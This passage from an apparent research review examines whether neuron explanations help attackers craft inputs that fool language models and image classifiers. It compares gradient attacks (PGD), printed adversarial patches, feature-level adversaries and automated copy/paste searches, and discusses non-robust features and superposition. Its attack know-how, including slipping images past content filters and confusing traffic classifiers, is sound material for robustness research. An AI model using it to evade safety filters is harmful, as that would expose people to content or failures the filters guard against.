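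Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions with a score of at least 0.8. For each description, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. An attacker trying to trigger a neuron would do almost exactly this. On average, the neuron fired in 64% of the sentences, even though any activation above zero counted as firing. The descriptions also covered only about half of the texts on which the neurons fired.

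In the failed cases, a neuron with the description "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years fired for "1959" but not for "2003". An attacker who followed these descriptions could choose a word that fits the description but doesn't trigger the neuron.

These neurons could earn high scores because the ten test texts were a poor sample. Five activated the neuron strongly, and five were random. If a neuron fires only for "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001", the test reveals the error only if one of the random texts contains "2001", which is very unlikely. Among the 300 neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

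Huang and colleagues then tested the effect on the output. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but set the chosen neurons to the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons described as relating to numbers did somewhat better than random.

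Neurons chosen by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task tested.

These results are strong evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to choose inputs that trigger neurons in GPT-2 XL. They are weaker evidence about the approach in general, since both the model and the method of description are now old.

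### Text written from newer descriptions

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) describes groups of neurons instead of single ones. Its method approximates a layer's activations as a sum of patterns, somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, but each pattern uses only a small share of the layer's neurons and its strength is never negative. The groups can overlap. For example, the patterns for different weekdays share a core of neurons and differ in a few others.

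A language model described each pattern from the texts in which it was strongest. It then wrote five sentences that should activate the pattern and five neutral ones. The researchers measured how closely the layer's activations matched the pattern in each sentence and compared the averages:

score = log(average match in the activating sentences ÷ average match in the neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is log 2, or 0.69. More than 75% of the patterns scored above zero. Scoring above zero is a low bar, because averages of 0.21 and 0.20 would also pass, and a description unrelated to its pattern would probably pass about half the time.

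In a separate test, Shafran and colleagues strengthened each pattern inside the model while it continued the words "I think that", and another model graded whether the text expressed the described concept. The patterns outperformed those from sparse autoencoders, but this test used activation steering instead of editing the input. The sentences showed that a description can predict what activates a group, and the steering showed that the group can influence the output. The researchers didn't check whether the sentences changed the output as the steering did.

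Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into parts that each relate to a small set of vocabulary words. They described the parts for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of four layers. For each description, a language model then wrote 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron's activation was higher for the matching texts by a statistically significant margin.

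| Tests by | What the descriptions are about | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Single neurons, GPT-2 XL | Neuron fires at all | 64% of sentences |
| Shafran and colleagues | Groups of neurons, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B | Better average match than in neutral sentences | More than 75% of descriptions |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Parts of single neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Significantly higher activation | 71% and 58% of descriptions (two layers) |
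| Avrahamy and colleagues | Parts of single neurons, Gemma 2 2B | Significantly higher activation | 46% and 47% of descriptions (two layers) |

The results from Avrahamy and colleagues are the most encouraging, because the neurons were a random sample rather than the best-explained 0.6%. However, the random baseline passed between 17% and 25% of the time, while a test at the 5% level should pass only about 5% of the time if the texts made no difference. Texts about any specific subject may therefore excite neurons more than neutral texts do. A pass also doesn't show how much the activation rose, which matters, as the "nobody" example showed.

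Many neurons need more than one description. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sorted the texts that activate a neuron into separate meanings and found about five per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models. They repeatedly checked each description against the neuron's activations and revised it. The final descriptions predicted activations with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and the layer.

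*DUNE* (2026) gives an example from a small Gemma model, in which one neuron responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. It is the textual counterpart of the neuron for clean rooms and igloos. In principle, an attacker could use a passage about cells to activate a neuron that the model also uses for software. But the attacker would miss this possibility if the neuron's description mentioned only one of these subjects.

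### Triggers that extend over a long text

An attacker who wants to insert a word needs a neuron that reacts to that word more or less wherever it appears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that neurons behave this way mainly in the earliest layers. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the texts that activated each one most, and estimated how much every preceding token contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three of the model's 32 layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation came from tokens further back.

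The usual descriptions of neurons can miss the earlier context a neuron depends on, a weakness Arora and colleagues call locality bias. For example, a neuron might fire on the word "court" only if the text mentioned tennis two sentences earlier. A list of its top activations, with the active word highlighted, would show "court" again and again, but inserting "court" into a text about a trial would not activate it.

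More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier token. An edit can therefore influence a word some distance away, so an experimenter who checks only the next word may miss the effect.

The estimates of each token's contribution rely on rates of change, as Carter and colleagues' estimates for middle layers did, so they don't rule out that a short text could activate these neurons. Tests by Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that generated texts often can, and the highest pass rate was in a layer well past the first three. But the usual descriptions leave out part of what makes a neuron fire, and an attacker would do better to write a whole passage than to insert a word.

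Arora and colleagues describe neurons differently. For each neuron, they record which earlier tokens contributed to its activation and which next words it made more or less likely. They then group neurons with similar records and have language models describe each group's inputs and outputs separately. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, one group relates to Texas and another promotes the answer "Austin". Someone editing a prompt needs to know both what activates a group and how it affects the output, and these descriptions cover both. The researchers scored the descriptions by how well they predicted contributions in a set of prompts. This scoring doesn't test whether a new prompt written from the descriptions would change the answer.

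### Groups in which single neurons hardly matter

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They ran ten million prompts through the model, noted the most influential neurons for each, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without this group the most likely word is "crucial".

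The researchers measured such changes with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities for the next word stay the same and grows the more they change. Switching off the group on prompts ending in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. To see how the six work together, the researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the six layers and then removed different combinations of the six.

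| Members of the group still active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four (the strongest and one other removed) | 0.65 |
| Three (a further one removed) | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron from the group, even the strongest, barely reduces the effect, although the strongest can produce most of the effect alone. The neurons are partly interchangeable, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting.

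This could help explain why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed GPT-2 XL's behaviour. If GPT-2 XL has similar groups, testing one neuron at a time would find nothing, even when the group is essential. But in a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy is a smaller obstacle to input edits than it first appears, because an edit that supplies the trigger reaches all the neurons in the group that respond to it, so an attacker doesn't have to choose among them. Removing a trigger, as the blue water did, is harder because the output may stay the same as long as a few of the neurons remain active. Redundancy also makes a successful edit harder to interpret, since the effect can't be credited to one neuron.

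The groups cover only part of the model's behaviour, so an attacker who wants to change a prediction will usually find no group to target yet. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. The largest category of groups completes common phrases such as "each other".

Shilov and colleagues also had a language model describe the groups, asking it for enough detail about the typical prompt to write more prompts like it. But they report no test of prompts written from these descriptions, and they warn that the labels in their classification of the groups may be inaccurate or too broad.

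Their nearest equivalent is a test on 8,000 existing prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the group was active. Switching off the group changed the prediction for most of these prompts, so "an" reliably triggers the group. But anyone who knows English could have predicted that the next word would start with a vowel sound. A harder test would use a group whose trigger has no obvious connection to its output, just as an igloo has no obvious connection to a clean room.

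## How do these inputs differ from adversarial examples found by optimisation?

An attacker who works from a neuron's description chooses an object or a word and hopes that the network responds as described. Optimisation doesn't need a description, because a program calculates how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then adjusts all the pixels at once. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person.

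### Following the gradient

The calculation produces a gradient, a list with one number for each input value. Each number is the rate at which some output changes as that value rises. In their survey of attacks and defences, Liu and colleagues describe a simple attack that uses only the signs of these numbers:

change in an input value = ε × sign of its gradient

Here ε is the largest change the attacker allows. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, they use the gradient of the network's error. To get a particular wrong answer, they can use the gradient of the difference between that answer's score and the right answer's score.

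Suppose a classifier looks at only four pixels, a, b, c and d, and computes the lead of "harbour" over "car park" like this:

lead = 3a − 2b + c − 4d

The gradient is (3, −2, 1, −4). If no pixel may change by more than 0.01, the attacker's best edit is to brighten a and c by 0.01 and darken b and d by 0.01. This raises the lead by 0.01 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 0.10.

That is a small gain, but a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Even if each has a weight of only 0.002 or −0.002, changing them all by 0.01 in the right direction raises the lead by about 3. In the flagpole example, "car park" led by 2, so this would be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the lead by only about 0.008, because most of the changes cancel out.

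In a real network, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a value moves past the allowed distance from the original, the program pulls it back to the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for 50 steps from each of five starting points, or 250 gradient calculations per picture.

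PGD is very reliable against a network with no defence. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used it to change each pixel value by up to 6% of the brightness range, aiming for wrong answers picked at random. The network gave the chosen answer for 100% of the altered pictures, and still did for 95% after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. None of the edits based on neurons has been nearly this reliable, apart from the word "trash".

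An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker without the weights can build a substitute model that imitates the target, attack the substitute and hope that the result also works on the target.

### A patch that anyone can see

A printed picture can't carry a precise change of 0.01 in every pixel of a scene. The adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets around this by changing only part of the picture, but changing it completely. Liu and colleagues write such a replacement with a mask, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

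edited picture = original × (1 − mask) + patch × mask

An adversarial patch is limited in area, but its colours can be anything. The attacker optimises one patch across many photographs and positions, so it can't rely on any particular background. This takes longer than attacking one picture, but the attacker does it only once and can then add the patch to pictures the program has never processed.

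A patch is as visible as the pasted igloo, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, because its pixels can form a dense pattern that resembles nothing in particular.

### Pictures that excite one neuron

Feature visualisation, which Carter and colleagues used to make their atlas, also follows a gradient, but it raises the activation of a chosen neuron or combination of neurons instead of the score of a wrong answer. It can start from random noise, so there is no original picture to preserve. The result is an exaggerated version of the trigger, although it may look quite unlike the photographs that normally activate the neuron.

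Text is harder to optimise than images because a program can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson et al., 2024) addresses this problem with a method for finding readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of the model.

A visualisation may activate the neuron without changing the answer the attacker cares about. The attacker also has to turn it into something that fits into an ordinary picture, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

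### Patches drawn by an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted patches that reliably fool a network and that people can describe. They made these patches, called feature-level adversaries, by optimising activations inside BigGAN instead of the patch's pixels. BigGAN is an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture over several layers. Because it has learned to draw natural-looking pictures, changing its activations tends to produce shapes and objects rather than noise.

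Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

1. Add a list of adjustable numbers to the activations in one of the generator's layers.
2. Run the remaining layers to produce a patch.
3. Paste the patch at a random place in a random photograph, where it covers one sixteenth of the area, with random changes in colour, sharpness, rotation and perspective.
4. Classify the photograph, calculate a loss, and adjust the numbers in the direction that lowers it.

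The loss has two parts:

loss = average of −log(probability of the target class) + penalty

The first part falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. In the basic version, the penalty measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, which discourages noise. But a patch could satisfy both parts by showing the target itself, and a patch that makes a network answer "fly" by showing a fly reveals nothing new. The researchers therefore also used a "disguised" version with a longer penalty:

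penalty = λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × fakeness + λ₃ × uncertainty − λ₄ × distance from the target

Each λ sets the weight of its term. Fakeness is measured by a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. The last two terms come from another classifier, which is given only the patch. Uncertainty is low when this classifier assigns most of the probability to one class, and distance is −log of the probability it assigns to the target class. Together, the terms favour a realistic picture of something identifiable other than the target.

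The disguise doesn't always work. One patch meant to produce "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and pattern also resemble a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch may make the crane less noticeable, leaving mostly the fish-like parts.

To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers compared seven versions, collecting 250 disguised patches for each. The pixel-level version, in the style of Brown and colleagues, was the least effective at changing the model's answer. When the researchers pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class as a control, the model gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024. The optimised patches must therefore supply something stronger than a small picture of the target.

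The researchers then tested printed patches. They made 100 more, printed the ten that had worked best on screen, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network recognised all nine objects without a patch. With a patch present, it gave the target class an average probability of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. This is a good result for printed patches, though it comes from the best tenth of those made.

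Transfer to another network was weaker. The researchers optimised patches against a group of seven networks and tested them on a ResNet50 outside the group. Many failed, but "a sizable fraction" gave the target class an average probability above 0.1. Two of the seven networks were adversarially trained ResNet50s, which may have helped the patches transfer.

### From a synthetic patch to a traffic light

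The patches suggest what the network associates with a class, but a person could misinterpret them. For example, patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained colourful circles, but they might have worked because of some other detail that nobody noticed. To test whether the circles were responsible, Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light, an ordinary object with colourful circles, into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

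The traffic light can't contain a hidden pattern optimised by the program, so the attack's success supports the idea that colourful circles matter. The researchers also found that adding a blue object could make the model classify an Indian elephant as an African one. They limited themselves to ten natural patches for each of these attacks.

This final step is the same as pasting in an igloo, but Mu and Andreas got their hypothesis from a neuron's formula. Casper and colleagues instead started with the confusion they wanted and used optimisation to find a feature that would cause it, without identifying any neuron. This let them choose both classes in advance, as Gandelsman and colleagues later did with neurons in CLIP.

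The researchers also tried a method inspired by the activation atlas, optimising pictures to represent each class as strongly as possible. The pictures for "fly" gave little hint of a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". A picture of what is typical of flies doesn't necessarily show what would make the model classify a bee as a fly. The features that would do this also depend on the starting picture, since patches optimised to make the model classify traffic lights as flies had different features from those optimised for bees.

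The evidence is weaker for the pasted objects than for the patches. For each attack, the researchers tried 50 photographs and showed the six in which the target class gained most. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. Later work automated the search for natural patches.

### What attackers and testers get

The table compares the kinds of input. The reliability figures come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

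| Input | Access to weights | Computing work | Visible to a person | Can the flaw be put into words? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Needed, or a substitute model | Up to hundreds of gradient calculations per picture | Hardly | Rarely | Near 100% without a defence |
| Pixel-level patch | Needed, or a substitute model | One long optimisation, then none | Yes, as an odd pattern | Seldom | Varies with the target class |
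| Picture optimised for a neuron | Needed | One optimisation per neuron | Yes | Often, after a person interprets it | Not designed to cause errors |
| Feature-level adversary | Needed, or substitute models | Under 400 hours, mostly on older graphics processors, for the whole project of Casper and colleagues | Yes, as shapes or objects | Often | Average probability of 0.31 for the ten best patches when printed |
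| Object chosen through neurons | Needed to find it, not to use it | A search through the neurons, then none | Yes | Yes | About 40% for the atlas patches, otherwise mostly unmeasured |
| Word written on a picture, against CLIP | Not needed | None | Yes | Yes | 36% to 95% for the four words in the earlier table |

Attackers have little reason to study neurons. If they have the weights, they can run PGD, which takes less effort and works more often. Without the weights, they can't inspect the neurons, but they can write words on a picture or try out objects until something works. Casper and colleagues point to a case in which people pasted smaller pictures into pornographic images to get them past automatic filters.

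Neuron explanations are more useful to an attacker who needs an object that won't attract attention. A person carrying an ordinary blue bag looks less suspicious than one carrying a printed pattern, and the bag's effect doesn't depend on accurate colours in every pixel. But the attacker could also find such an object by using feature-level patches instead of neurons.

A tester can work out which photographs to add to the training data from a description such as "colourful circles make bees look like flies", but not from thousands of altered pictures, although those do prove that the classifier is vulnerable. The tester can also check the description on new photographs, try it on another model without access to its weights, and explain it to users. Feature-level patches also revealed an association between the class "bikini" and a particular type of skin, which a developer would want to know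 about even if nobody attacked the model.

The patches can also be used for training. Casper and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures for five pairs of similar classes, including the whales and sharks from the activation atlas. This raised accuracy at telling the two classes apart by an average of 42 percentage points. This result doesn't show that the networks would resist other kinds of attack.

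### Patterns that predict the answer but are easy to change

Small pixel changes and pasted objects might work because of the same flaw in the network. Researchers disagree about why networks are vulnerable to small changes, and two of their explanations roughly correspond to the two kinds of neurons that make good targets for pasted objects.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the training data. Suppose photographs of dogs tend to contain a faint texture that people can't see. A network that learns the texture will classify ordinary photographs better, but an attacker can change the texture without making the dog look any different. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a non-robust feature. Crawford and colleagues restate the definition, which treats a feature as a calculation that gives each class a number. In words:

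usefulness = average number that the feature gives to the right class

robust usefulness = the same average after an attacker has lowered each number as far as the size limit allows

A non-robust feature is useful by the first measure but not by the second. The main experiment for this idea has four steps:

1. For each training picture, choose another class at random, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.
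2. Change the picture slightly, until a trained network answers "dog".
3. Label it "dog", although it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set have the wrong labels. Yet the new network classifies ordinary photographs clearly better than chance. It can have learned this only from the small changes, so they must contain real information about the classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the test to medical pictures and notes that the labels would look wrong to a radiologist.

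Crawford and colleagues reproduced the result, along with a harder version in which every class gets the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content consistently points to a wrong answer. The new network still learned something about the right classes.

They argue, however, that some adversarial examples are "bugs" of one particular network. To identify these, they trained four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. If a change to a picture strongly affects the average output of these networks, it probably uses a pattern in the data. If it affects only the network under attack, they count it as a bug. A sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs when the changes had to be small, but most used patterns in the data when larger changes were allowed.

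Adversarial examples that exploit bugs rather than non-robust features are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to transfer, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the original answer in 86% of cases. The difference between bugs and features is a matter of degree, as they acknowledge, and transfer is an indirect test of what a network has learned. But their results suggest that non-robust features explain many adversarial examples, though not all.

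Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. These features are similar to spurious cues such as the fingers for "band aid", except that people can see fingers but not these features.

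### Features that share neurons

The rival explanation, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature has its own direction, as in a sparse autoencoder. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. This arrangement, called superposition, can make neurons polysemantic.

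Overlap means that other features affect the reading of each feature:

reading of a feature = its own strength + sum over other features of (strength × overlap)

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with 50 others, and the network ignores readings of that feature below 0.2. In an ordinary photograph, two of the others might each have a strength of 0.5. They add 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker could instead raise all 50 by 0.05, which adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the network responds as if the feature were present. The changes would look like noise because the 50 features need not have anything else in common.

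Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first in toy models. Each model has 20 neurons and is trained to reconstruct 100 made-up features. It stores more of them when fewer are active at a time. They trained 30 models with different proportions of active features, and vulnerability to the attack from the 2022 work rose with the number of features per neuron (a correlation of about 0.99). Adversarial training made the toy models store fewer features, and the remaining overlap was about half that of ordinary models.

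Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while an attack with a single gradient step raised it only to 128.

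This evidence is weaker than the toy results. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on its vulnerability. They couldn't think of another reason for the better reconstructions, but adversarial training changes many things about a network. Shi, Li and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested alternative explanations.

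### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues made a more specific prediction. If attacks exploit overlap, the overlap should determine which input values an attack changes. For a simple linear network, the best small change has a formula:

best change ∝ Eᵀ (w of the target class − w of the original class)

Here w is a class's list of weights, and E is the table that converts inputs into activations. Eᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped, converts the difference back into changes to the inputs. In toy models with up to three times as many classes as dimensions, PGD found nearly the same changes (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). When the toy models had as many dimensions as classes, the classes didn't overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

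The toy models also suggest why attacks transfer between models. When inputs were unrelated, models trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when inputs were correlated in a way that allowed only one arrangement.

The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared its effect on the eight classes other than the original and the target with the effect predicted from the overlap between class weights. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

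| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.16 |

Overlap predicts the attacks well only in networks with severely restricted space. With ten dimensions for ten classes, it predicts little, yet Shi and colleagues report that the networks remain about as vulnerable. Something else must explain most of that vulnerability, perhaps overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

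### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this depends on the task and the network. They used sparse autoencoders to calculate each feature's share of the total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features:

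effective features = e^(entropy of the shares)

Two features with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

In small image classifiers with two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Networks with more neurons were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later ones gained many.

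This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always comes with less superposition. The toy results could still hold, because a network could store more features and still arrange them to interfere less harmfully. The conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results may also come from the different measures and training images. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody knows how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

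Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the neurons. Elimadi tested this in toy models with 70 weak features, which counted as non-robust, and 30 features that were 30 times as large, which counted as robust. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every setting.

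The set-up makes this result hard to avoid. At one setting, about three strong features are active at a time, with values near 5.7, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of that length, or about 1, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. An attack can therefore easily overwhelm any weak feature, and the model loses little by ignoring such a feature. The experiment shows that the two explanations can fit together, but it doesn't show that they do so in image classifiers.

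Other explanations are still possible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the many dimensions along which a picture can vary without changing the class a network assigns it.

Superposition could explain why pasting in an object might work on one network but not transfer to another. An edit that exploits two features sharing a neuron should work on another network only if that network arranges the features similarly. This could be why the igloo failed on the other networks, but the igloo neuron may not come from superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough room to keep all its features separate.

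## Do the edits work beyond the examples that were published?

Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale made InceptionV1 classify it as a great white shark. This example leaves open whether the ball also works on other photographs of whales, and whether an attacker can find an equally misleading object for other pairs of classes, such as photocopiers and printers. It also leaves open whether the ball fools other networks, and whether the same kind of error happens on unedited photographs.

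An edit that works on other images may not work on other networks, and vice versa. An object might fool one network on nearly every photograph of a whale without affecting any other network, or it might fool every network on only one photograph.

Carter and colleagues tried their patches on 1,000 photographs of a class, and Mu and Andreas tried four edited pictures on three other networks. Later tests are much larger, but in most of them the researchers chose the misleading content without using neuron explanations. Those tests measure how often visible content misleads a network, but they don't measure how often an explanation would have led an attacker to that content.

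### An automatic search for things to paste

To come up with the traffic light that turned a bee into a fly, a person had to interpret synthetic patches. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, handed this step to a program called SNAFUE. It takes feature-level adversaries, the patches optimised inside an image generator, and looks for ordinary pictures that activate the network in a similar way. To make photocopiers pass for printers, it works as follows:

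1. Optimise 30 synthetic patches that push photographs of photocopiers towards "printer", and keep the best ten.
2. Run each patch through the network by itself and record the activations of the last-layer neurons. The network is a ResNet18 with 512 such neurons, so each patch becomes a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding.
3. Compute the same kind of list for a large collection of ordinary pictures.
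4. Discard pictures for which "printer" is among the network's ten most likely answers. Of the rest, keep the 300 that most resemble one of the synthetic patches.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random places into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "printer" most.

For this pair of classes, the program found pictures of cats.

The collection holds 265,457 pictures according to the paper, although the sources it lists add up to 20,000 fewer. They include ImageNet's validation photographs and pictures of materials and textures. The program measures resemblance by cosine similarity:

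similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

Suppose there are three neurons and a synthetic patch has the activations (3, 4, 0). A picture with (6, 8, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 to the patch, while one with (0, 3, 4) has a similarity of 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. A picture with (0.3, 0.4, 0) also has a similarity of 1, though it barely activates the neurons. Similarity alone therefore can't identify a strong patch, so the program has to finish by pasting in the candidates and checking what happens.

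If a neuron's activation varies a lot among the ten synthetic patches, it probably isn't what makes them work, so the program reduces its weight in the comparison, in some cases to zero.

Casper and colleagues score a patch by its net success rate:

net success rate = share of photographs classified as the target with the patch − share classified as the target without it

If the network already mistakes 4 of the 50 photocopiers for printers, and the patch raises this to 29, the net success rate is 58% − 8% = 50%. The subtraction matters for similar classes because a network often confuses them even without the patch.

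### Nine old attacks and 5,000 new pairs

The researchers began with all nine ImageNet attacks they knew of that had succeeded with pasted images. Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the earlier work on feature-level adversaries had each contributed three. The igloo and the cradle don't count here because they come from a network for scenes. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases they showed features similar to the original ones. It also found some new ones.

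The same confusions exist in a ResNet18, which is encouraging because Carter and colleagues had studied InceptionV1, a network with a different design. But all nine attacks were on the list because they had worked before.

A broader search is more informative. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers took the five classes the network most easily confuses with it and looked for ten patches per pair. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, pairing photographs of ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related targets, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". They chose these because a car's vision system could endanger pedestrians by failing to recognise them.

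| Test | Patches | Net success on at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all patches | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Similar classes, patches cut from pictures of the target class | not stated | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all patches | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

(The paper prints 19.5% for the best patches, but 963 ÷ 5,000 is 19.3%.)

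For roughly one in five pairs of similar classes, the program found an ordinary picture that fools the network on at least half of the photographs, which amounts to hundreds of such flaws in a single network. For the other pairs, it searched a quarter of a million pictures and found none that worked as often.

The patches cut from pictures of the target class are a control. They went through a similar selection and did better than the misleading patches. An attacker who wants the answer "printer" is therefore more likely to succeed by pasting in a printer, although that answer is hardly a mistake when the image contains one. In the earlier work on feature-level patches, pictures of the target class had almost no effect. They probably did better here because the classes resemble each other, the patches are larger, and the program kept only the best candidates.

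The rates are higher than someone would get by thinking of one object and pasting it in, for two reasons. Each patch covers about 15% of the photograph, so it also hides a good part of the original evidence. The program also seems to have picked its best patches on the same 50 photographs that the researchers used to score them.

Some successes don't reveal anything new, either. To make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter meant to exclude the target class had failed to remove. In other cases, the ten patches have no obvious feature in common, or they share too many to tell by looking which one misleads the network. For one pair of dog breeds, several patches share brown fur, eyes, noses and green grass.

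### Why half the patches worked and almost none did

Only one of the 1,000 traffic patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs. But 54% of the patches fooled the network on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. Reporting only the results for at least one photograph could make these attacks sound common.

The results don't conflict, because each patch gets 50 chances to succeed once:

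chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^50

If a patch succeeds on 1.5% of photographs, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 is 1 − 0.985^50, or 53%. Patches this weak would therefore be enough to produce the reported figure, yet one of them would almost never succeed on 25 photographs out of 50.

The calculation assumes that all patches are equally strong and all photographs equally vulnerable. If that were true, more than 99% of the pairs would have had at least one success among their ten patches, but 13 of the 100 had none. Some pairs must be much easier than others. Photographs probably differ too. If a picture of a jersey has a street in the background, for example, the model might already give "streetcar" a fairly high score, and almost any patch could then change its answer to "streetcar".

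The gap is just as large for similar classes. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some patch fooled the network at least once.

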